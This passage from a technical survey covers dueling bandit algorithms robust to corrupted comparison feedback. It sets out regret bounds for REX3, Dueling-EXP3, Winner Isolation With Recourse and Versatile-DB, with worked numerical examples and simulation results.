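Because of that division, the algorithm cannot use a very small γ. At K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the best settings are η ≈ 0.00008 and γ ≈ 0.028, and each of the three regret terms is about 28,000. REX3's γ would be about 0.003. Dueling-EXP3's expected regret is proven to be at most 6(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 171,000 here. A modified version adds a small bonus to each estimate and achieves regret of the same order with high probability.

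Without constants and logarithms, the two rates compare as follows for K = 10:

| Rate | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √(KT) | about 3,200 | about 32,000 |
| K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | about 21,500 | about 464,000 |

Saha and colleagues also ran both algorithms on 20 arms, with a Borda winner that changed every 500 rounds in one test and preferences that drifted at random in another. Dueling-EXP3 had lower regret than REX3, and both did better than choosing duels at random. The tests violated REX3's assumption that each arm has a utility, so they provide little evidence about which algorithm is better when that assumption holds.

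### Why Borda regret costs more

The lower bound of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3) comes from a matrix in which half the arms are good and half are bad. Arms in the same half beat each other with probability 1/2, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9. One good arm, chosen at random, beats the bad arms with probability 0.9 + ε instead, which makes it the Borda winner.

Duels between good arms don't reveal which of them is special. To find the special arm, the learner has to play good arms against bad ones, at a regret of about 0.2 per duel, even though it may know from the start which arms are bad. This takes on the order of K/ε² duels. If the learner plays another good arm instead, its regret is on the order of ε per round, or εT in total. The adversary chooses ε = (K/T)^(1/3) so that both options lead to regret of the same order. At K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, ε is about 0.0215, and both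 K/ε² and εT are about 21,500.

The preference matrix in this argument never changes, so the learner would incur the same extra regret with uncorrupted feedback. That regret comes from the Borda benchmark, not from the adversary. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) likewise proves a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for fixed preferences when arms have d known features.

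Saha and Gupta get regret of order √(KT), up to logarithms, from the same one-bit feedback on the same arbitrary matrices, so the feedback does not explain the higher Borda regret either. They measure how often a fixed arm would have beaten the arms that the learner played, so the learner never has to play an arm only to find out how others do against it. Their benchmark can favor a different arm than the Borda score does, since an arm that does well against the learner's choices may do badly against the rest.

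With only two arms, this difficulty disappears because the only informative duel is between the best arm and its rival. That duel adds half the gap to the regret, and total regret is of order 1/Δ up to logarithms. With three or more arms, the T^(2/3) rate remains in later work. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) shows that it is still the best possible when each duel also affects which situation the learner faces next. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives an algorithm for both honest and adversarial feedback, and its regret against an adversary has the same dependence on T.

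### A fixed gap

For the intermediate case in which one arm's running average Borda score always leads by a margin Δ, Saha and colleagues propose a second algorithm, Borda-Confidence-Bound, which does not require Δ as an input. It plays random pairs of different arms and, after t rounds, estimates each arm's average score with a margin of error of 2√(K log(2KT/δ)/t), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Once one arm's lowest plausible score exceeds every other arm's highest plausible score, the algorithm plays that arm against itself for the remaining rounds.

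The algorithm's regret is at most 64(K/Δ²) log(2KT/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The half-good, half-bad matrix gives a lower bound of order K/Δ², compared with K/Δ for ordinary bandits. Dropping losing arms early would not help, because the algorithm still needs random opponents to measure Borda scores. With K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the constant 64 pushes the upper bound above one million at T = 1,000,000, so the bound guarantees nothing.

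The fixed-gap condition also rules out the attacks of the previous section, because an adversary that makes the best arm look worse in the early rounds violates it immediately. Borda-Confidence-Bound could then commit permanently to the wrong arm, as Interleaved Filter does.

### The price on honest feedback

REX3 never commits permanently to an arm. With γ set for the worst case, the 1,520-round attack that defeats Interleaved Filter at Δ = 0.1 only lowers REX3's probability of drawing arm 1 from 50% to about 47%. Ignoring random fluctuations, its total regret over a million rounds rises from about 1,010 with uncorrupted feedback to about 1,160.

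REX3 resists the attack because each result changes its weights very little, but this also means it takes tens of thousands of honest rounds to settle on the better arm. Its honest regret of 1,010 is about 30 times the minimum of 34. In a run a hundred times longer, its regret would be about 10,000 and the minimum about 46.

Gajane and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations based on search-engine data. REX3 did very well in short runs and with many arms, but its regret grew like √T. Algorithms designed for uncorrupted feedback did better in long runs because their regret grew like log T.

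Dueling-EXP3 has even higher regret. It draws arms uniformly at a rate of γ for the whole run, and the average Borda score over all arms is always 1/2. If the best of ten arms has a score of 0.7, each uniform draw loses 0.2 on average. With γ at about 0.028, these draws alone add about 5,700 to the regret over 1,000,000 rounds, even if no result is corrupted.

The bounds for both algorithms hold for any number of false results, but regret on the true preferences can exceed them by an amount of order C. When C is small, the √T or T^(2/3) term dominates. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes the same trade-off in ordinary bandits, where robustness to an adversary comes at a "heavy price". As of 2015, dueling algorithms offered either regret of order log T, which a few hundred false results could ruin, or regret of order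 √T, which stayed nearly as high when no results were false.

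## The first dueling algorithm with losses in proportion to the corruption (2018–2021)

In 2018 and 2019, researchers found algorithms for ordinary reward bandits with regret that is logarithmic in T on uncorrupted feedback and grows in proportion to the corruption. Agarwal and colleagues published the first such algorithm for dueling bandits in 2021. Its regret bound has this form but with large factors, and the algorithm's constants are so large that it can take millions of rounds to start avoiding bad arms.

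### Elimination in layers

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the corrupted version of the ordinary bandit problem in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. Their adversary is weak, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

The starting point is active arm elimination, which plays the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward is clearly below another's. Like Interleaved Filter, it can drop the best arm because of a few false results near the start. If the learner knows the total corruption C, it can prevent this by adding C/n to its margin of error after n plays of an arm, since C units of corruption can shift the average by at most that much. But the wider margin delays every elimination, so regret grows with C even if none of the feedback is corrupted.

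To avoid this, Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of the algorithm: a fast copy that uses the normal margin, and a slow copy that runs in about one round out of C, chosen at random. The adversary doesn't know which copy will run next, so on average only about one unit of its corruption reaches the slow copy. With δ = 0.01, the slow copy receives at most 7.6 units in 99% of runs, whether C is a hundred or a hundred thousand. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

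If the total corruption C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, which is 20 layers at T = 1,000,000. Layer ℓ runs in each round with probability 2^(−ℓ), so lower-numbered layers are faster. When a layer drops an arm, every faster layer drops it too. If C is 1,000, layer 10 is the fastest one that receives only about one unit of corruption. The faster layers may keep playing a bad arm until layer 10 drops it. Layer 10 needs roughly as many plays to do this as a learner with uncorrupted feedback would, but it runs in only about one round out of 1,024.

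The bound therefore multiplies C by the regret on honest feedback. Up to logarithms, corruption adds a term of order KC Σ 1/Δ. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 1,000, this term is 900,000, whereas playing a bad arm in every one of a million rounds would give a regret of only 100,000. Layer 10 would run about 977 times in those rounds, or 98 times per arm, but detecting a gap of 0.1 takes more than a thousand plays per arm.

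### Growing epochs and random choices

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single algorithm, BARBAR, whose name stands for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It never drops an arm. It divides the run into epochs, and in epoch m it does the following:

1. Plan about nᵢ = λ/Δ̂ᵢ² plays of each arm i, where Δ̂ᵢ is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ is a constant that grows very slowly with K and T. The length of the epoch is the sum of these plans.
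2. In each round, draw an arm at random, with probability nᵢ divided by the length of the epoch.
3. At the end, compute each arm's average reward from this epoch alone. The new estimated gap is the distance to the best average, after subtracting a margin of error from that average, but never less than 2^(−m).

At least one arm always has the smallest allowed gap estimate, 2^(−m), and BARBAR plans λ4^m plays of it in the next epoch. The minimum epoch length therefore quadruples each time, while an arm with a gap of 0.1 gets roughly 100λ plays in every later epoch.

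Choosing arms at random prevents the adversary from concentrating on rarely played arms. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the adversary corrupts 500 of them. An arm with a 90% chance of being drawn gets about 9,000 plays, 450 of them corrupted, while an arm with a 1% chance gets about 100 plays, 5 of them corrupted. Both have 5% of their plays corrupted, so neither average can shift by much more than 0.05.

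Because epochs grow longer, corruption in one epoch does less and less damage in later ones. Data from past epochs affects the current one only through the number of plays and the margin of error. In the proof, the error a corrupted epoch leaves in the gap estimates shrinks eightfold with each later epoch, while the number of times BARBAR could play a bad arm because of that error grows fourfold, so the damage halves each time. If 1,000 units of corruption lead to 1,000 extra plays of a bad arm in the next epoch, they lead to at most 500 in the one after that and about 2,000 in total.

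This can happen to each of the K arms, so corruption adds a term of order KC to the regret. In the example where the layered algorithm's term was 900,000, this term is 10,000. The rest of the bound is Σ log T/Δ, up to a logarithmic factor. Even without corruption, regret is of order √(KT) on the hardest problems, where gaps are about √(K/T). With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, BARBAR's KC term reaches that size when C is about 316.

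An example from Gupta and colleagues shows that BARBAR's regret can actually include the factor K. The best arm always has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, but the adversary changes the best arm's reward to 0 for one whole epoch, so all arms look equally good. BARBAR then plans to play every arm equally often in the next epoch, which makes that epoch about K times longer than it would have been and leads to regret of order KC in that epoch alone.

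Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, reduce the corruption term from KC to C. They fix the length of each epoch in advance, so the adversary can no longer lengthen it, and give all the spare rounds to the arm that led the previous epoch. Because that arm may be a bad one, they also lower the allowed probability of error with each epoch.

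### Why the method does not carry over to duels

In an ordinary bandit, every play of a bad arm gives the learner useful information, because it measures that arm's reward on the same scale as the best arm's, whatever other arms the learner has played.

Duels have no such scale when the only assumption is that a Condorcet winner exists. A learner that ran BARBAR on each arm's average win rate against random opponents would choose the Borda winner, which is arm 2 in the first section's three-arm matrix. To learn an arm's gap, the learner has to play it against the Condorcet winner, which it hasn't yet identified. Agarwal and colleagues write that duels between two losing arms add regret "without providing any meaningful information about the Condorcet winner".

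That is a little too strong, because such duels can rule out an arm, as arm 2's wins over arm 3 do in the matrix. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how much such duels help when the feedback is honest and the only goal is to find the winner. Suppose there are 100 arms, and the Condorcet winner beats each of the others by a gap of only 0.01. Testing every arm against the winner takes on the order of 99/0.01² = 990,000 duels. If each losing arm also loses to ten other losing arms by 0.3, the learner can look for one of those ten opponents instead, which takes on the order of 11,000 duels in all. (Both figures leave out logarithms.)

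But these duels can show that arm 3 is not the winner without showing how far behind the winner it is, and a method like BARBAR needs that distance to set how often it plays arm 3.

### Winner Isolation With Recourse

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm estimates the Condorcet winner and the gaps at the same time. In every round, it plays its current guess at the winner, called the anchor, against an arm drawn at random. The algorithm needs T and the allowed probability of failure δ as inputs, but not C or the gaps. It begins with a random anchor and an estimated gap of 1/2 for every arm.

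At the start of epoch m, it plans nᵢ = λ/Δ̂ᵢ² plays of each arm, as BARBAR does, with λ = 2304 ln(40K² log T/δ). Each round then has three steps:

1. Draw the left arm at random, with probability nᵢ divided by the length of the epoch. The right arm is the anchor.
2. Play the duel and add the result to a running tally of wins between those two arms. This tally covers the whole run.
3. If the left arm now has more wins than the anchor in their tally, it becomes the new anchor.

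At the end of the epoch, the algorithm estimates new gaps from that epoch's results alone:

1. If one arm was the anchor in at least half the rounds, qᵢ is arm i's estimated chance of beating that arm, and the anchor's own q is 1/2. Otherwise, qᵢ is arm i's estimated chance of beating whichever arms were anchors.
2. The new estimate is 1/2 − qᵢ − Δ̂ᵢ/8, where Δ̂ᵢ is the old estimate, but never less than 2^(−m). Subtracting an eighth of the old estimate allows for noise.
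3. If every estimate is above 2^(−m), the algorithm lowers the smallest one to 2^(−m).

This last step, the rounding rule, matters only when no arm was the anchor for half the epoch, since an arm that was the anchor that long gets the minimum estimate automatically. When the anchor keeps changing, every arm could look worse than the average anchor. Without the rounding rule, the next epoch might then be too short to outweigh old corruption.

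The table shows how this works on the three-arm matrix, with gaps of 0.05 for arm 2 and 0.20 for arm 3. It assumes honest feedback, no noise and arm 1 as the anchor throughout.

| Epoch | Length, in multiples of λ | Chance that the left arm is arm 1 | arm 2 | arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 12 each | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 48 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 163 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 543 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
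| 6 | 1,618 | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| 7 | 4,628 | 89% | 11% | 0.7% |

From epoch 7 on, arm 2 gets about 500λ plays per epoch, even though each epoch is almost four times as long as the one before. Its regret per epoch therefore stays about the same. There are at most on the order of log T epochs, so total regret on honest feedback grows like log T.

The left arm is random, so to be sure of falsifying the next result while arm 1 is the anchor, an adversary has to reverse arm 1's result against all K − 1 other arms. With ten arms, guaranteeing one false result adds 9 to C.

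Old false results do not fade from the tally as they do from the gap estimates, but honest duels outweigh them. The attack that defeated Interleaved Filter involved two arms with a gap of 0.1 and lasted 1,520 rounds. Here, half of those rounds pit the anchor against itself, so the two arms meet about 760 times, and arm 2 ends up about 152 wins ahead. Another 760 honest duels between the two arms erase this lead, and arm 1 becomes the anchor again after about 3,040 rounds. If each round's regret is half the sum of the two gaps, the attack adds only about 150, compared with nearly 100,000 for Interleaved Filter.

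### The bound and its proof

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Winner Isolation With Recourse is at most of the following order, up to logarithmic factors in K, 1/δ, 1/Δ and log T:

K²C/Δmin + K² Σ 1/Δ² + Σ log T/Δ

Both sums run over the losing arms. C counts only reversed results in comparisons that involve the Condorcet winner, so the adversary can reverse every result between two losing arms without raising the bound.

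The proof treats a wrong anchor as another kind of corruption. If arm 3 plays while arm 2 is wrongly the anchor, the algorithm takes the result as evidence of how arm 3 does against the best arm. That evidence may be misleading, but no more so than a result the adversary has reversed. If the anchor is wrong in D rounds, the gap estimates are therefore no worse than they would be with the right anchor and D more false results for each arm. False results between losing arms don't matter because they affect only rounds in which the anchor is wrong, and the proof already counts all of those as corrupted.

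What remains is to show that D is small:

1. Once an epoch has at least 2C/Δmin rounds, arm 1 always ends it with the smallest allowed gap estimate, whichever arms were anchors, because it beats every other anchor by at least Δmin. In later epochs, the left arm is therefore arm 1 with probability at least 1/K. The earlier epochs contain on the order of KC/Δmin rounds, and the proof assumes the worst about all of them.
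2. False results can put arm i ahead of arm 1 in their tally, but not for long. Each false result shifts the difference in wins by 2, and each honest duel shifts it back by 2Δᵢ on average. It takes about C/Δᵢ duels to undo C false results. The proof allows 4C/Δᵢ, plus a term of order 1/Δᵢ² for bad luck.
3. After each duel that leaves arm i ahead, the algorithm may need about K rounds to draw arm 1 as the left arm again. D is therefore of order K(C/Δmin + Σ 1/Δ²).

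Each wrong-anchor round can distort the estimates of all K arms, so its effect on regret is of order K. Multiplying D by K gives the terms K²C/Δmin and K² Σ 1/Δ². One factor of K comes from waiting for arm 1 and the other from the number of distorted estimates. The factor 1/Δmin arises because a false result moves the tally much more than an uncorrupted duel does when the gap is small.

The bound has the form researchers wanted. It grows linearly with C, as it must, and on honest feedback it grows with T only like Σ log T/Δ, up to a factor of order log log T. It also holds with high probability, not just on average. However, the factor multiplying C can be large. With ten arms and all gaps at 0.1, K²/Δmin is 1,000, so each false result can add 1,000 to the bound before constants and logarithms. Regret over a million such rounds cannot exceed 200,000 (by Agarwal and colleagues' definition,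 which adds the two gaps), so the bound guarantees nothing once C exceeds 200.

Even with no corruption, K² Σ 1/Δ² is 90,000 in this example, while Σ log T/Δ is about 1,240. Leaving out constants and the smaller logarithms, the two terms would be equal only when log T reached 1,000, or T = e^1000. Agarwal and colleagues correctly describe their result for honest feedback as "asymptotically optimal", but this has little bearing on runs of any realistic length.

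### A first epoch longer than the run

The large value of λ makes things worse. The proof requires the noise in each estimated win rate to be at most an eighth of the arm's previous estimated gap Δ̂, for every pair of arms and in every epoch. After n plays, the margin of error is √(36 ln(4/β)/n), where β is a small probability of failure. Keeping this below Δ̂/8 gives λ = 36 × 64 × ln(4/β) = 2304 ln(4/β).

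With K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, λ is about 32,000. Every arm starts with an estimated gap of 1/2, so the first epoch has 4Kλ rounds, or about 1.3 million, and the run ends before the algorithm estimates any gaps. The anchor can still improve, but the left arm is uniformly random throughout. Suppose all gaps are 0.1 and arm 1 is always the anchor. Regret, counted as half the sum of the two chosen arms' gaps, is then about 45,000. Picking both arms at random would give 90,000, and the minimum on honest feedback is about 310.

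For comparison, BARBAR's λ for the same K, T and δ is about 10,600 and its first epoch has about 106,000 rounds.

The algorithm's performance improves slowly as runs get longer. The estimate after the first epoch is 1/2 − qᵢ − 1/16, which is at most 7/16. This is below the epoch's minimum of 1/2, so every arm's estimate stays at 1/2 and the second epoch is just like the first. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, all the estimates remain equal until the end of the fourth epoch, after about 29 million rounds, when the algorithm starts to favour the best arm as the left arm. Over a trillion rounds, its regret would be about 19 million, compared with about 3 million for √(KT), the rate for fully adversarial feedback without its constants.

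In the two-arm example, the million-round run also ends before the algorithm learns to avoid arm 2, with a regret of about 25,000 on honest feedback, compared with about 1,010 for REX3. The attack adds very little to either regret, so REX3 is the better choice for a run of this length, with or without an adversary.

The design might still work well in practice with a much smaller λ, because the constants come from a worst-case proof, but the theorem wouldn't cover that choice. With λ = 400, the first epoch would have only 16,000 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues don't report simulations that would settle whether a smaller λ works. Saha and Gaillard later simulated runs with 20% and 40% of the results flipped, but did not include the algorithm in their comparison.

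### Is the factor 1/Δmin necessary?

Agarwal and colleagues prove a lower bound of only order C, which the upper bound exceeds by a factor of K²/Δmin. They leave open whether the 1/Δmin factor is unavoidable. It might be, partly because the Condorcet condition is so weak that knowing arm 1 beats arm 2 gives no information about how arm 1 compares with arm 3. They also ask whether stronger assumptions, such as strong stochastic transitivity, would allow a smaller corruption term. In ordinary bandits, BARBAR already had a corruption term that did not depend on the gap.

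Within a year, Saha and Gaillard partly answered this question. They proved a bound whose corruption term is just 2C, with no K or Δmin, assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists. Their bound is for pseudo-regret, however, so it doesn't settle whether a high-probability bound can avoid the factor.

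## One algorithm for both honest and adversarial comparisons (2022–2026)

Almost every part of Versatile-DB, the algorithm behind the 2C bound, comes from work on ordinary bandits. Its regret is of order Σ log T/Δ on honest feedback and of order √(KT) when an adversary picks a new preference matrix every round, and the user doesn't have to specify in advance which kind of feedback to expect. This is a best-of-both-worlds guarantee, and Saha and Gaillard were the first to prove one for dueling bandits without assuming that every arm has a utility.

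### Two players, one duel

The idea goes back to a heuristic that Ailon and colleagues called Sparring. It runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one choosing the left arm and the other the right. The copy whose arm wins the duel gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. In simulations with six arms and up to 32,000 rounds, Sparring had lower regret than Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and two other reductions in all 16 test settings.

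Ailon and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for Sparring on honest feedback. Algorithms for honest rewards rely on each arm having a fixed average reward, but in Sparring an arm's reward depends on what the other copy plays, and that copy is still learning. In the first section's three-arm matrix, arm 2 wins 95% of its duels while the other copy plays arm 3, but only 45% once the other copy moves to arm 1. The two copies might get stuck in a bad state together.

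The two reductions with proven bounds avoid this problem by holding one side fixed. Doubler draws the left arm from the arms that the right-hand copy played in the previous epoch, which adds a factor of log T to the regret. MultiSBM keeps a separate copy for each possible left arm, and its regret is of order Σ log T/Δ for large T. Both proofs assume that each arm has a utility.

The worry about Sparring was justified for some algorithms. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, simulated an ordinary bandit in which the best arm's average loss alternates between 0 and 1 − Δ while every other arm's alternates between Δ and 1, so the gap stays at Δ. UCB1 and Thompson sampling, two standard algorithms for honest rewards, had almost linear regret. A player in Sparring faces shifts of this kind, so it needs an algorithm that tolerates them.

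Saha and Gaillard's reduction is Sparring with losses instead of rewards. The left and right players each pick an arm. A player's loss is 1 if its arm loses the duel, 0 if it wins, and 1/2 if both players picked the same arm, so the two losses always add up to 1.

Now compare each player with a fixed arm k, leaving its opponent's choice unchanged. Against arm b, arm k would lose with probability 1 − P(k, b). Against arm a, it would lose with probability 1 − P(k, a). The two players' regrets against arm k therefore add up to

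1 − [1 − P(k, b)] − [1 − P(k, a)] = P(k, a) + P(k, b) − 1.

If k is the Condorcet winner, the right-hand side is Δₐ + Δ_b, which is twice the regret of the duel. Dueling regret is therefore half the sum of the players' regrets. The calculation requires only that P(i, j) + P(j, i) = 1, so it holds for any preference matrix, including one that changes every round.

As an example, let the left player pick arm 2 and the right player arm 3:

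| Player | Chance that its arm loses | Chance that arm 1 would have lost instead | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, with arm 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| Right, with arm 3 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Half the sum is 0.125, the same as the direct calculation in the first section. The left player's regret is negative because arm 2 beats arm 3 more often than arm 1 does. Neither player's regret is meaningful alone, which matters in the proof below.

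The reduction turns any bandit algorithm into a dueling algorithm with the same bound, if that bound holds even when losses depend on past choices. Saha and Gupta had already used it for their √(KT) bound on arbitrary matrices. Saha and Gaillard expect it to preserve other properties too, such as tolerance for delayed feedback.

### Versatile-DB

Since 2012, it had been an open question whether one ordinary bandit algorithm could be optimal for both honest and adversarial rewards. Some earlier algorithms started with a method for honest feedback and switched permanently to an adversarial method if the feedback looked suspicious. Others started with an adversarial method and added exploration. Both approaches had extra logarithmic factors in their regret in at least one of the two cases.

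Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, does neither. It is a form of mirror descent, which chooses probabilities by balancing low estimated loss against a regularizer, a term that discourages putting all the probability on a few arms. Its Tsallis regularizer is the sum of the square roots of the probabilities.

Versatile-DB gives each player its own copy of this algorithm. A player keeps an estimated total loss L(k) for every arm, starting at 0, and does the following in round t:

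1. Choose the probabilities p(k) that minimize Σ p(k)L(k) − 2√t Σ √p(k).
2. Draw an arm with these probabilities, independently of the other player.
3. If the arm loses, add 1/p(k) to its total. If it wins, add nothing. If both players drew the same arm, add half of 1/p(k).

The division in step 3 is importance weighting, which keeps the estimates correct on average, as in REX3.

The solution to step 1 is p(k) = t/(L(k) − x)², where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Once both players mostly play arm 1, the total loss of an arm with gap Δ exceeds arm 1's by about Δt, so each player draws that arm with probability close to t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). For Δ = 0.1 and t = 1,000,000, this is about once in 10,000 rounds.

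Adding up 1/(Δ²t) over the run gives log T/Δ² plays of a worse arm, each with a regret of about Δ, for a total of log T/Δ. More exploration would waste rounds, and much less would leave too high a chance of settling on the wrong arm. Zimmert and Seldin show that with any power other than the square root, the regularizer would have to depend on the unknown gaps to reach this rate.

Versatile-DB therefore follows both rules for robust algorithms from the section on attacks. It never discards an arm, and it chooses arms at random. Its only inputs are the number of arms and the current round number. Saha and Gaillard also describe a version in which both players draw from one shared set of probabilities. It has the same bound, and they expect it to do better in practice because the players pool what they learn.

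### How one analysis gives both bounds

Leaving out small terms, the standard analysis of mirror descent bounds a player's regret by

Σₜ (2/√t) Σₖ √pₜ(k).

Half of this comes from noise in the loss estimates, and half from the regularizer, which keeps some probability on bad arms. The bound holds for any sequence of losses. The inner sum is at most √K, which it reaches when all K probabilities are equal. The sum of 2/√t over T rounds is at most 4√T, so a player's regret is at most about 4√(KT). Dueling regret is the average of the two players' regrets, and the exact bound is 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preference matrices.

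With honest feedback, the probabilities can't stay equal for long, because then the regret would be larger than the bound allows. Zimmert and Seldin call the property behind this argument self-bounding. Let arm 1 be the Condorcet winner, let R be the regret, and let pₜ(k) now be the average of the two players' probabilities for arm k. The argument uses two facts:

- R is exactly Σₜ Σₖ Δₖ pₜ(k), summed over the losing arms.
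- R is at most Σₜ Σₖ 2√(pₜ(k)/t), also summed over the losing arms, plus small terms.

Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the exact expression gives

R = 2R − R ≤ Σₜ Σₖ [4√(pₜ(k)/t) − Δₖ pₜ(k)].

The bracket is a square root minus a straight line, so it has a maximum. It peaks at p = 4/(Δ²t), where its value is 4/(Δt). No choice of probabilities can make the sum larger than that, and adding up 1/t over the run gives about log T. The regret is therefore at most about Σ 4 log T/Δ. The exact bound is

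Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δ + 4 log T + 1/Δmin + (3/2)√K + 8.

The argument does not require estimating gaps or checking whether the feedback is honest. Earlier proofs needed reliable gap estimates, which are hard to get from importance weighting because dividing by tiny probabilities makes the totals very noisy.

Saha and Gaillard had to change one step for duels. The exact expression for R holds for the two players together but not for either one alone, as the regret of −0.25 in the example shows, so they add the players' upper bounds before subtracting the regret. They call the proof a "clever combination" of the reduction and the existing analysis, and don't claim technical novelty.

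The result still settled an old question by giving the first bound for honest duels with a Condorcet winner that avoids both a 1/Δ² term and a K² term. The bound is optimal only up to a constant factor. For small gaps, its leading term, 4 log T/Δ, is 16 times the minimum, log T/(4Δ).

### Adding false results

When an adversary falsifies results, the players' losses come from the falsified results. Let R′ be the regret according to those results and R the regret under the true matrix. The upper bound holds for any sequence of matrices, so it still applies to R′, and only the exact expression changes.

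False results can make bad arms look better than they are, which lowers R′ below R. In a round with arms a and b, however, R′ depends only on how arm 1 would have done against a and against b. The adversary can therefore lower R′ only by altering arm 1's results, and by no more than the number of results it alters. If C counts the altered results that involve the Condorcet winner, R′ is at least R − C. The same steps as before give

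R′ = 2R′ − R′ ≤ 2R′ − R + C,

and the right-hand side is at most the honest bound plus C. The true regret R is in turn at most R′ + C, so it is at most the honest bound plus 2C.

False results between two losing arms don't matter because one of the two players pays a loss of 1 whatever the adversary does.

Versatile-DB runs the same way whatever the value of C, which appears only in the proof, and the inequality R′ ≥ R − C holds for any amount of corruption. The algorithm is therefore agnostic to C without additional components such as the layers of Lykouris and colleagues. The adversary must be weak, because importance weighting is correct on average only if the adversary fixes the results before the players draw their arms.

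For ordinary bandits, Zimmert and Seldin's bound grows only with √C once C is large. Saha and Gaillard explain that it bounds R′ and not R. Converting it to a bound on R adds C, which makes it consistent with the rule that regret must grow in proportion to C. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) later tightened the bound. It derives the √(KT) rate as the limit of the corrupted case for large C, so a single optimization problem covers everything from honest to fully adversarial rewards.

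### The bounds in numbers

With K = 10, all gaps equal to 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, regret cannot exceed 100,000, because each round adds at most 0.1. For this case, the table compares two bounds for Versatile-DB with the corruption term of Winner Isolation With Recourse, leaving out that term's constants and logarithms. All three count C in the same way.

| C | Honest bound + 2C | Worst-case bound + C | K²C/Δmin |
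|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,130 | 12,650 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 8,130 | 13,650 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 26,130 | 22,650 | 10,000,000 |

The worst-case bound on regret measured against the falsified results is 4√(KT) + 1, or about 12,650, whatever the value of C. Bounding regret under the true preferences adds C. At C = 1,000, the other Versatile-DB bound is about 8,100, less than a tenth of the largest possible regret, while K²C/Δmin is ten times that maximum and therefore uninformative. Both Versatile-DB bounds hold for the same run, so the smaller one applies. They cross at a C of about 6,500, and neither is informative when C exceeds about 87,000.

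With ten arms, guaranteeing one false result in a duel with arm 1 adds 9 to C, so when C is 1,000, the adversary can do this in only 111 rounds.

The two-arm attack that defeats Interleaved Filter is a harder test. With Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, Versatile-DB's bound is about 750 without the attack and 1,360 with it. REX3's estimated regret is similar in a run of this length. But in a run a hundred times longer with honest comparisons, Versatile-DB's bound is only about 950, while REX3's regret is about 10,000.

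The guarantees are weaker for short runs. With ten arms and gaps of 0.1, the worst-case bound exceeds 0.1 per round until T reaches 16,000, so it gives no useful guarantee before then. The logarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two only at about 200,000 rounds.

Zimmert and Seldin reduce the constants with a different loss estimate. It subtracts 1/2 from a loss before dividing by the probability and adds 1/2 back afterwards, which makes the estimate less noisy. For an ordinary bandit, this cuts the leading term to a quarter of its size but adds a term of 28K log T. With the ten arms above, the total bound falls only from 6,130 to about 5,430. The improvement was much larger in their simulations with honest rewards, where this version came close to Thompson sampling and had far lower regret than the other algorithms.

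### Average regret and tied arms

Versatile-DB's guarantee is for pseudo-regret. When a fixed Condorcet winner exists, pseudo-regret equals the average true regret over many runs, so the guarantee doesn't limit how large the regret can be in a single run.

A better proof would not remove this limit. Zimmert and Seldin cite a result by Auer and Chiang that no ordinary bandit algorithm can have both the optimal pseudo-regret on honest rewards and the optimal high-probability bound against an adversary. Saha and Gaillard say that the result extends to duels, and that high-probability bounds for both cases must include extra logarithmic factors.

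The same paper has a simpler algorithm, RR-DB, with a high-probability bound for honest feedback. RR-DB plays all pairs of remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once it clearly loses to any other. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 34,500. Saha and Gaillard could not remove the extra factor of K from this bound with the usual methods for duels. Because RR-DB drops arms permanently, the attack on Interleaved Filter also works against it.

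The logarithmic bound also needs a unique best arm. In the proof, the negative term −Δp controls the probability of each losing arm, but an arm with a gap of 0 has no such term. Zimmert and Seldin can remove one arm from the sum because the best arm's probability is 1 minus the other arms' total probability, but this works for only one arm. If two arms tie for best, only the √(KT) bound remains.

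A tie for the best arm may be harmless in practice. Zimmert and Seldin simulated an ordinary bandit with one bad arm and a growing number of equally good ones, repeating each setting 1,000 times. Regret did not rise as they added good arms. They conjecture that the requirement of a unique best arm is an artifact of the proof.

### Simulations with random flips

Saha and Gaillard compared Versatile-DB with RUCB, RMED, REX3 and Double Thompson Sampling, an algorithm for honest duels, and averaged the results over 20 runs. In their corruption tests, they randomly reversed 20% or 40% of the results the learner saw. Each of the ten arms had a strength θ, and arm i beat arm j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). In the "Medium" test, three arms had strength 1, three had 0.7 and four had 0.4. In the "Hard" test, the strengths fell in steps from 1 to 0.1.

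All the algorithms did considerably worse with more flips. Versatile-DB had the lowest regret throughout and tended to settle fastest, even in the Medium test, where the logarithmic bound doesn't apply because three arms tie for best.

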